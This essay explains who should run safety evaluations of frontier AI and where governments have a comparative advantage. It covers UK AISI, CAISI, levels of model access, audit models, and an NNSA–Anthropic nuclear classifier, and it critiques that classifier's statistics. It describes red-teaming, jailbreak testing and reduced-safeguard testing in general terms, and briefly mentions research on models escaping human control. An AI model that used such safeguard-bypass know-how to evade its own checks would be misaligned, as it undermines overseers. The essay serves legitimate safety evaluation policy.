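# What governments can do better than AI developers in frontier AI safety

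## Who tests frontier AI, and how governments came to take part

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called developers, train them. Prominent developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that can repair a hospital's software can also help someone break into it, and one that can tutor a chemistry student may be able to answer questions about nerve agents. Developers therefore test their models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and use the results to decide what protections a model needs.

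Until late 2023, developers did nearly all of this testing themselves. The UK and the US then set up government bodies to do some of it, and others followed. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries. The British and American bodies have examined many leading models before public release, which they can do because the developers let them.

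### What a safety evaluation does

A safety evaluation gives a model tasks related to a particular harm and compares its performance with a baseline, such as the scores of human experts or earlier models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published after its first year of work, describes the institute's methods. The cheapest is a bank of questions, where the model answers and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task. In cyber security, this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model has to find something hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get its help with, for example, the steps of a particular crime.

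An uplift study is slower than any of these. Some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the difference between the two groups' results estimates what the model adds. This method comes closest to showing whether the model makes a dangerous person more dangerous, which is what a government wants to know. Nobody can run such a study for every risk, so the institute started with automated tests and moved to the slower methods only when the early results looked worrying or surprising.

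Capability testing measures what a model can do. Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to get past the protections around those abilities, mainly the training that makes the model refuse and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Capability testers want refusals removed, because a model that refuses a question about growing a pathogen may still know the answer. Safeguard testers need the refusals left exactly as customers and attackers will encounter them. Judging a risk requires both results, because weak filters are a minor fault on a model with no dangerous knowledge but a serious one on a model that can troubleshoot the making of a weapon.

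Neither kind of test can prove that a model is safe. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers stopped too early and a more patient attacker would do better. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for its evaluations to certify that a model is safe, and it did not claim to have found the most a determined user could get out of a model.

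### The parties

Developers do most of the testing. They have access to the model throughout training, they hold its weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and their staff know best how to get good performance out of it. They also decide who else can examine it. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research provide a second opinion from outside the company that sells the model. Some private firms also build tests for governments. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks, through a partnership with the US government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

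The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the government, tests models before and after release. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public supercomputers. It also gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, a framework that other researchers can build on.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI negotiates access with developers, runs evaluations and acts as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. It can turn to other agencies for specialist knowledge of weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, has staff who can recognise a dangerous answer about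 nuclear weapons, and it has already worked with Anthropic on identifying such answers. The national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors mostly run, add scientists and secure facilities, and some of them design nuclear weapons.

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group chaired by CAISI, brings these bodies together to build tests and run red-teaming exercises jointly. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

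Private evaluators are also independent of the developers, but the AI Security Institute cited access to information as a reason to involve the state. To work out how a model could contribute to an attack, testers often need highly sensitive details about how the attack could be carried out and who might attempt it. Even a private evaluator that hires good chemists ordinarily cannot read intelligence reports.

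### Levels of access

What testers can find depends on how much of the model they can access. The lowest level of access is the public product, which anyone with an account can test. It is a poor basis for a safety evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the product's protections can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can keep testers from collecting enough answers for sound statistics. Because the product is already public, the results also come too late to affect the model's release.

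Pre-deployment access is permission from the developer to test a model before release. Testers usually get black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, but can't see its inner workings. Time matters as much as permission. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI estimated that its most thorough tier of testing would take several weeks. The institute tries to save time by designing its tests and outlining its reports before the model arrives, which is sensible but leaves little room to follow up on an unexpected ability.

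Another kind of access is to a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. Only the developer can supply this version, and developers have reason to be careful, because a model that refuses nothing would also help a malicious tester with a cyberattack. The AI Security Institute considered this access essential for measuring capability, and also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. Charnock and colleagues still class access to a model without refusals as black-box, because the tester sees only its answers.

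The deepest level of access is to the model's weights and internals. A tester with full access can watch the numerical activity inside the model as it works, alter that activity, and retrain the model as the test requires. Developers can also give partial access, such as showing testers the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 50,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask questions might have to ask tens of thousands of times before seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without having to see it.

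Developers grant this level of access sparingly and often limit outside evaluators to black-box access. They worry that someone could use the deeper access to reconstruct or steal the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled interface, or by having evaluators test on site. However, any government can download and examine an open-weight model without asking, because its developer has published the weights.

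Testers also need information from developers. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, the company attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it. Full internal reports and transcripts would let the evaluator check the claim.

### From the first institute to the agreements of 2026

The UK acted first, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* quotes Sunak's argument that only the companies had tested new models until then, and that governments should not rely on them to "mark their own homework". The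 chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the institute in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and developers at the summit agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

The US created its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, following an executive order from President Biden in 2023. The institute signed its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. Under these memoranda, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The US institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

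Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. On 14 February, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Under the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it gained a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's work did change somewhat, although Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that it would not. In 2023 the government had listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore, but in 2025 it ruled out work on bias.

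In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, but the new centre kept the job of testing AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and to defend American companies, including those it tests, against what the department considered unnecessary regulation abroad.

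On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement does not break that figure down by depth or stage of release, so it is weak evidence of how thorough the testing was. Two other details matter more for what governments can add: developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government taking part.

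The institutes have kept changing since. In July 2026 the UK government broke up the department that housed UK AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. In September President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

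Government testers still rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and in October 2026 the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Even when a developer is willing, access may depend on the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the US centre as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

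Neither body has the staff to repeat everything that developers and private evaluators already do. Which work should they choose, and does that choice make them independent of the companies they test?

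## What comparative advantage means, and how to tell who has it

In economics, a party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other valuable work to do the task than another party would, even if the other party could do it faster. Developers have more money, better-paid researchers and fuller access to their own models than governments do, and they are probably quicker at most tasks that involve a model. If governments took on only the tasks they do better than developers, they might be left with very little.

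David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), used the idea of comparative advantage to explain why countries trade. In his example, making a unit of cloth takes 100 men a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and making a unit of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both. But the 90 men Portugal needs to make a unit of cloth could instead make 1.125 units of wine, while England's 100 could make only about 0.83. England gives up less wine to make cloth, so it should make the cloth and Portugal the wine. In a footnote, Ricardo applies the same reasoning to two workmen, one of whom is a fifth better than the other at making hats and a third better at making shoes. Both gain if the better workman makes only shoes and the other makes the hats.

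### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to a government team and a developer team, shown here with invented numbers. Each team can spend a month on threat assessments (studies of who might misuse a model and how) or on alignment experiments (tests of ways to make models behave as intended).

| | Assessments in a month | Or experiments in a month | What one assessment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
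| Government team | 2 | 2 | 1 experiment |
| Developer team | 3 | 12 | 4 experiments |

The developer team is faster at both jobs. Suppose each team does some of each. The government team splits its month evenly and finishes 1 assessment and 1 experiment. The developer team spends a third of its month on 1 assessment and the rest on 8 experiments. Together they produce 2 assessments and 9 experiments. If the government team does only assessments and the developer team only experiments, they still produce 2 assessments, but 12 experiments instead of 9. If the developer team had to do both assessments, it would have time for only 4 experiments and the government team could add 2, for a total of 6.

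The advantage depends on what else the government team could be doing. If it hired better researchers and could run 10 experiments a month, it would give up 5 experiments for each assessment. The developer would then have the comparative advantage in assessments, even though the government's assessments were no worse than before. A team that is bad at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, unless the trade-off is the same for both teams. So a government can use comparative advantage to divide up the work, but not to judge whether its own share will be done well enough to act on.

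### Speed, legal authority and independence

People who say that a job belongs to government may mean that government can do it with fewer people or in less time. That is absolute advantage, not comparative advantage. The government has none in the example above, but it may have some in reality. A weapons designer at a national laboratory, for example, can probably recognise a dangerous answer about warheads faster than anyone a developer could hire.

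People who say a government is better placed to do something may also mean that the law lets nobody else do it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, notes that some national security evaluations may be open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information. In those cases there is no trade-off to compare, because the developer can't produce the evaluation. But *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that some industry staff can get security clearances, and that companies are shut out completely only from the most sensitive material in certain fields. Much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance.

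Or they may mean that people can trust the government's results because it isn't selling the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for independence. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and the access. They also need the means to run and repeat their tests, and institutions that can keep the work going. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In these cases, evaluators who designed a test but did not control what it ran on had at most partial independence. UK AISI has far more resources than the African projects, but it is in a similar position when it writes its own test and depends on the developer for the model.

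Whether an evaluation is independent also depends on who is relying on it. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, a think tank on European policy, reports that governments around the world want to rely neither on companies' own claims nor on classified American assessments. A US evaluation of Claude may be independent of Anthropic, but the Japanese government still has to trust the US government's account of the results.

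A government may have good reason to do independent work in which it has no comparative advantage. If it repeats a developer's test and gets the same answer, the public has better grounds for believing the result, even though the work looks wasteful by Ricardo's standard.

### Where the trade analogy breaks down

Threat assessments have no market price, unlike the wine in Ricardo's example, so a government has to guess both what its work is worth and what it gives up to do it. Nothing obliges the developer to use the time it saves for alignment research, either. In the worked example, the 3 extra experiments happen only if it does. The company could instead move those researchers to a product launch, and the government would then get no extra alignment work in return for its assessments.

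Conflicts of interest are another difference. A buyer can inspect a bolt of cloth, but a government that leaves a test to the developer may not be able to check the result. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that developers gain from favourable evaluations of their own products, and that private evaluators who need repeat business from developers may also be lenient. A developer's test can therefore be poor value even if it costs little.

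Safety testing also differs from trading cloth for wine, because a secret test is useless without a model to run it on. UK AISI and Anthropic tried one way of combining the two with OpenMined, which builds privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from outsiders. The design would keep the questions secret from Anthropic and the model's weights secret from UK AISI, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. The trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and an open biology dataset, so it did not test whether either side would trust the method with real secrets. With real secrets, neither UK AISI nor Anthropic could produce the result alone, however it divided its time.

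Ricardo also assumed that workers and capital mostly stay in their own country. If they moved freely, he wrote, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. AI researchers can move between government and companies. UK AISI has recruited from leading companies and universities, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, and companies can recruit from UK AISI. Hiring can therefore take away an advantage that depends on a talented team much more easily than one that depends on classified archives, legal powers or close relations with intelligence agencies.

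### How other industries divide the work

Without prices, one way to work out who should do what is to look at other risky industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes by who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cyber security at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

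Public bodies tended to do more of this work under four conditions:

- The audit involves sensitive information.
- It is costly to verify that a firm is following the rules.
- The risk is uncertain.
- Third parties could suffer serious harm.

Stein and colleagues call the combination "criticality". Public bodies were also more involved in industries with a few dominant firms, where there are fewer companies to audit. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

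Stein and colleagues scored each industry as low, medium or high on each condition, using stand-ins where they had no direct measure. For the cost of verification, for example, they looked at how invasive the testing was. The link between the conditions and public involvement is weaker than the summary suggests. Medical software scored low on sensitive information but had the third-highest public involvement of the nine industries. Radio devices scored high on it, because of export controls, yet private auditors do most of the auditing. In this sample, sensitive information alone does not predict who does the auditing, so governments should be careful about resting their whole case on it.

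Stein and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit of their study. They describe how audit regimes are set up, but they don't measure how well any of them works or show that the four conditions cause public auditing. They assume that a regime works better when the auditor's strengths suit the conditions. That is plausible, but nine cases can't establish it, and some of these arrangements probably result as much from political history as from good design.

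For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in evaluations that combine critical risks, sensitive information and deep access to the model. Private auditors could handle company governance, most security audits and routine benchmarks under public supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a larger private role because most governments struggle to hire and keep experts and to keep pace with new models. It proposes that private auditors should do most of the work while public authorities set and enforce the standards. Both proposals put government above the auditors, but they differ on whether a government can become good enough to run the hardest technical tests itself.

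### Sorting individual tests

Thurnherr and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the audit study, bring the question down to single evaluations. Their memo is about who should develop a test, which means choosing the method, writing the questions and deciding how to grade the answers. Someone else may then run it. They describe four approaches:

- **A government institute develops the test.** It can use classified information, keep the test secure and stay independent of developers. This takes a lot of public resources and does little to build up expertise elsewhere.
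- **The institute works with contractors.** It gains specialist skills and can still use classified material, but has to coordinate the work. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale's partnership with the US centre, seems to fit here.
- **Outside groups develop the test with grants.** The money can come from governments or developers. Grants encourage experiment and replication, but the public body has less control over quality.
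- **The developer does it.** This is cost-effective and draws on the most expertise, but it brings the conflict of interest.

Thurnherr and colleagues choose among them by asking first who is capable of developing the test, and then which of those parties is most suitable, given its speed, its independence and whether a public body could tell if the test did not work. The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text lists eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table below applies these criteria to a classified test of whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, and to a jailbreak test, in which testers use cleverly worded prompts to get a public model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The entries are illustrative judgements and do not come from the memo.

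| Criterion | Classified nuclear test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare, and mostly inside government | Varies with the subject of the forbidden request |
| Sensitive information | Essential to the questions and the grading | Usually little, though testers may keep a working attack private until the developer fixes it |
| Urgency | High if no test exists, but few people can write one | High at each release, which favours whoever is quickest |
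| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in a public body, since the harm would fall on outsiders | Mixed: developers want to find holes but also to report strong safeguards |
| Model access | Little for writing the questions, more for tuning the prompts | Repeated access to the protected product |
| Development cost | High, because of cleared staff and secure facilities | Low to begin with, but it recurs as models change |
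| Expertise in the method | Question writing, grading and elicitation | Skill at attacking models, common among developers and private testers |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard for anyone without clearance | Easy, because another tester can try the same prompt |

Thurnherr and colleagues say that test developers need more model access when they tune their prompts to one particular model, and that AI developers are warier of granting access before release. Test developers also need more access when the AI developer plans to publish the model's weights, because a malicious user could then retrain the model and the testers have to be able to do the same.

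By these criteria, government is better placed to run the nuclear test, while developers and outside groups are better placed to run the jailbreak test, with a public body checking some of the results. The memo divides its own examples similarly. It assigns government institutes a test, requiring deep access, of whether a model provides detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. For a test of cyber misuse that needs only prompts and replies, it recommends funding outside groups and perhaps requiring developers to build tests that others can verify.

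The criteria do not quite measure comparative advantage, because they leave out what the same people would otherwise be doing. That hardly matters for the nuclear test, because few warhead designers would otherwise be running alignment experiments. It matters more for jailbreaks, since someone who is good at breaking safeguards could instead work on drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and an institute with limited staff has to choose. UK AISI tests safeguards, although plenty of others can. The better justification for this work is the institute's independence, since a company has a motive to report that its own safeguards hold.

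### What officials and commentators say only government can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a criterion close to comparative advantage when it chooses research, looking for solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". It also considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it worse. AISI does not explain in its research agenda how to tell what government delivers best. The criterion fits its work on criminal misuse well, because that work draws on law enforcement and national security partners. It fits less well with research on whether models could escape human control, which developers and private evaluators also study.

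The America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, puts the claim more strongly. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI for national security capabilities, evaluate foreign AI and coordinate classified threat assessments across agencies. It adds to the list buying AI for government use and "horizon-scanning", or anticipating where the technology is heading.

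These claims are not equally convincing. Only the government can buy things for the government, but that is not evidence of skill. Its advantage in coordinating classified assessments comes from legal authority. But anyone with enough computing power can evaluate a foreign model whose weights are public. And the think tank's own example of a small office that could do the horizon-scanning is Epoch AI, a private research group.

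Being the only party allowed to do a job gives the government little advantage if the job isn't done. The same brief calls the federal government "structurally unable" to meet these needs. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, while the brief puts the median software engineer's pay in the industry above $500,000. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time staff and had received $30 million in total since its founding, so the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year.

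Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and is wary of heavy regulation, defended the US institute in early 2025, when a White House memo on firing recently hired federal staff put almost all of its employees' jobs at risk. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball called measuring catastrophic risk "obviously a government function", because there would be little point in having a government that did not deal with threats such as engineered diseases. This argument from duty would hold even if developers could do the measuring at lower cost, so it can't settle who has the comparative advantage.

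Ball's practical argument is closer to Ricardo's. The institute already had the staff and the testing agreements, and rebuilding them elsewhere would waste effort. Ball also thought the institute should publish tools and guidelines that help private organisations build tests for hospitals and other industries, since it could never write a test for every use of AI.

### Why a specialist still needs general skills

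A government that did only what it was comparatively good at could lose the ability to judge everything else. When developers sent it test results, for example, its staff might be unable to tell whether the evaluations had been done carefully. The UK's AI Security Institute says governments have to "deeply understand the technology". In October 2026, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* called for the US government to rebuild its own expertise.

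*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes a "verification asymmetry", in which AI systems improve faster than anyone's ability to check them. Taylor, who set up the US centre and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools to close the gap.

Regulators that assess products themselves need more technical specialists than those that mainly supervise private auditors. Stein and colleagues found that such specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself. Governments can't count on companies to supply the technical knowledge, because the firms that learn most from inside access don't always share it. Stein and colleagues give the example of oil companies' research on climate change.

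The objection is a good one, and a small change to the worked example shows how much it changes the conclusion. Suppose that a government team which stops running experiments gradually loses track of how models behave, and its output falls from 2 sound assessments a month to 1. If spending a quarter of its time on experiments is enough to keep its skills up, it would produce 1.5 assessments and half an experiment a month, which is more of both than if it did only assessments. These numbers are invented too, but the reasoning holds wherever practice at one task keeps people competent at another. A government should still put most of its effort where its comparative advantage lies, and treat some general research as necessary for doing that work well.

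How much technical ability governments need is hard to say, but at a minimum their testers need to be able to run a model themselves and judge how well a developer has elicited its capabilities. The AI Security Institute already trains models further to find the limit of what they can do. Developers are almost certainly better at this, but if the institute couldn't do it, it would have to trust developers when they report low scores.

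Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI in the United States would need hundreds of staff if the risks prove high. They scaled the staffing of regulators in other industries to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they call the result a first approximation. Among comparably critical industries, medical devices gave the lowest estimate, 100 to 200 people, and nuclear cyber security gave the highest, as many as 2,000. Even 100 people would be more than three times the staff that the America First Policy Institute counted at CAISI.

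## Classified nuclear evaluations

Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing how to build one. In the United States, the people with this knowledge work for the government or its contractors, and the law stops them from sharing much of it. A developer is less likely to run this test well by itself than any other test it might want to run.

### Why a company can't do the work alone

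Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some information about nuclear weapons belongs to a category called Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. That would include information a student worked out in a university library. Most other government secrets are ordinary information until an official decides to classify them. Anyone who shares Restricted Data with reason to believe that others will use it to harm the United States can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so.

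In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources. The government accepted that the science was public, but argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government later dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that year.

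Language models are good at combining scattered public facts, and Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's answer as Restricted Data even if every piece came from public sources. This is a prediction, because the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts. They also say that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer if they suspected its model of revealing secrets. Government testers have weaker powers over most other risks, where they depend on voluntary agreements.

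The law makes it very difficult for a developer to run an ordinary evaluation. Evaluators have to write questions that would matter to a weapons designer and know the right answers to grade the model's. Uncleared staff can't see the classified material they would need for either task, and if they managed without it, they might have created Restricted Data themselves. A government expert also couldn't tell the company which of its model's answers about warheads was correct without confirming a secret.

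Security clearances help AI developers only a little with classified nuclear evaluations, because the government decides who gets a clearance and what they can read with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* says that some of the company's researchers hold clearances.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, ran into the same difficulty when it held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that the experts saw little prospect of progress without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The workshops therefore covered the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials instead of weapons design.

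### How the NNSA and Anthropic divided the work

The best-documented attempt to get round these limits began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the pilot would run until February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Because the model ran in that environment, NNSA staff could ask their questions and judge the answers without the questions or answers leaving a secure system.

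After a year of this work, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says in its August 2025 announcement that the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company see it.

Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as harmful or benign, much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA could not share classified examples to test it, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test cases. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes,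 and they repeated the cycle.

The NNSA focused on the work that required knowledge only it had and left the software to Anthropic, as comparative advantage recommends. Neither could have made the classifier alone. Anthropic supplied the model, though, and it runs the classifier on its own service, where it decides how much traffic to monitor. When the classifier was announced, Anthropic was monitoring only part of that traffic.

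### What the test results support

In preliminary testing on the synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic took these results to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The test was too small to support that. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. In a set of 300, that gives about 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones.

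A classifier that sometimes flags benign conversations could still make no errors on 80 of them. If it wrongly flags a proportion *p* of benign conversations, the chance of no errors in 80 is (1 − *p*)^80, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter a great deal, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose that users have a million such conversations and that 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are harmful. This proportion is invented, but the real one is probably also very small. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. For several false-alarm rates, the table shows how many false alarms there would be and how many benign prompts the classifier would have to pass without error to rule out a higher rate.

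| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flags that are real | Error-free benign prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 1 in 390 | 80 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About half | 30,000 |

The true rate may be far below 3.7%. But the calculation also assumes the 80 prompts resemble what real people ask, which is doubtful because a company generated them from a set of examples. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If any prompts were used for both, the scores are probably too high.

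When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some users' conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which looks at several flagged conversations together for more context. False alarms then take much less work to handle, since nobody has to read 37,000 conversations if software can clear most of them. The error rate that matters is therefore the one for both steps combined, but Anthropic's announcement gives figures only for the first.

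The classifier flagged members of Anthropic's red team, who were sending deliberately harmful prompts and did not know it was running. This is mildly encouraging, but a real proliferator would try harder to make their prompts look like a student's questions.

The misses matter as much as the false alarms, because an attacker who found a wording that the classifier missed could keep using it. The test had about 220 harmful prompts, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 9%. This evidence suggests that the classifier catches most of what the NNSA considers dangerous and is useful as long as there are other protections as well.

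### Does AI add to nuclear risk?

All this effort assumes that advice from a model could help someone build a bomb. One reason to doubt this is that the basic physics is old. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified the result. Phillips argued that if a mediocre physics student could do this, almost any intelligent person could, so the government should guard plutonium more carefully.

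Nuclear material is much harder to obtain than a weapon design. The Frontier Model Forum calls access to high-quality nuclear material the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of knowledge. International rules put unirradiated plutonium in the most sensitive category of material at 2 kilograms or more, and sites that hold material in this category have several independent layers of protection. The forum suggests that it may be better to test and strengthen those protections than to concentrate on what AI models can do. AI companies have an interest in someone else doing that work, but the point about material is still sound.

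Anthropic's published priorities have shifted in the same direction. In May 2025 its safety policy still had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four categories of catastrophic risk, none of them specifically nuclear. The weapons thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, are for chemical and biological weapons.

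One of Anthropic's criteria for choosing priorities is that AI must clearly add to a risk beyond what other technologies already do. Nuclear weapons might well not meet this criterion, because building one requires a few kilograms of closely guarded metal. The NNSA's findings may also have influenced the decision, but outsiders have no way to know.

AI might help an attacker obtain nuclear material. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops were most concerned about theft of this material and sabotage of nuclear sites. They thought a model might piece together a site's layout and suppliers from public documents, help refine a plan of attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long published a lot about its operations, which mattered less when attackers had to request the documents and read them themselves. The forum describes these abilities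 as theoretical and its findings as preliminary.

If theft and sabotage are the main danger, the NNSA's classifier covers only part of it. The classifier flags conversations about weapons development, and someone planning a break-in does not need to discuss warheads. A better test would be to have a model plan an attack on a realistic site. The testers would again need secret information, this time about guards, alarms and control systems, so government would keep its advantage, but it would need different specialists.

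Knowledge may also matter more to a state than to a terrorist group. A country that already enriches uranium has overcome much of the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and good advice on weapon design might save it time. But it also has its own physicists, so it is hard to say how much a model would help.

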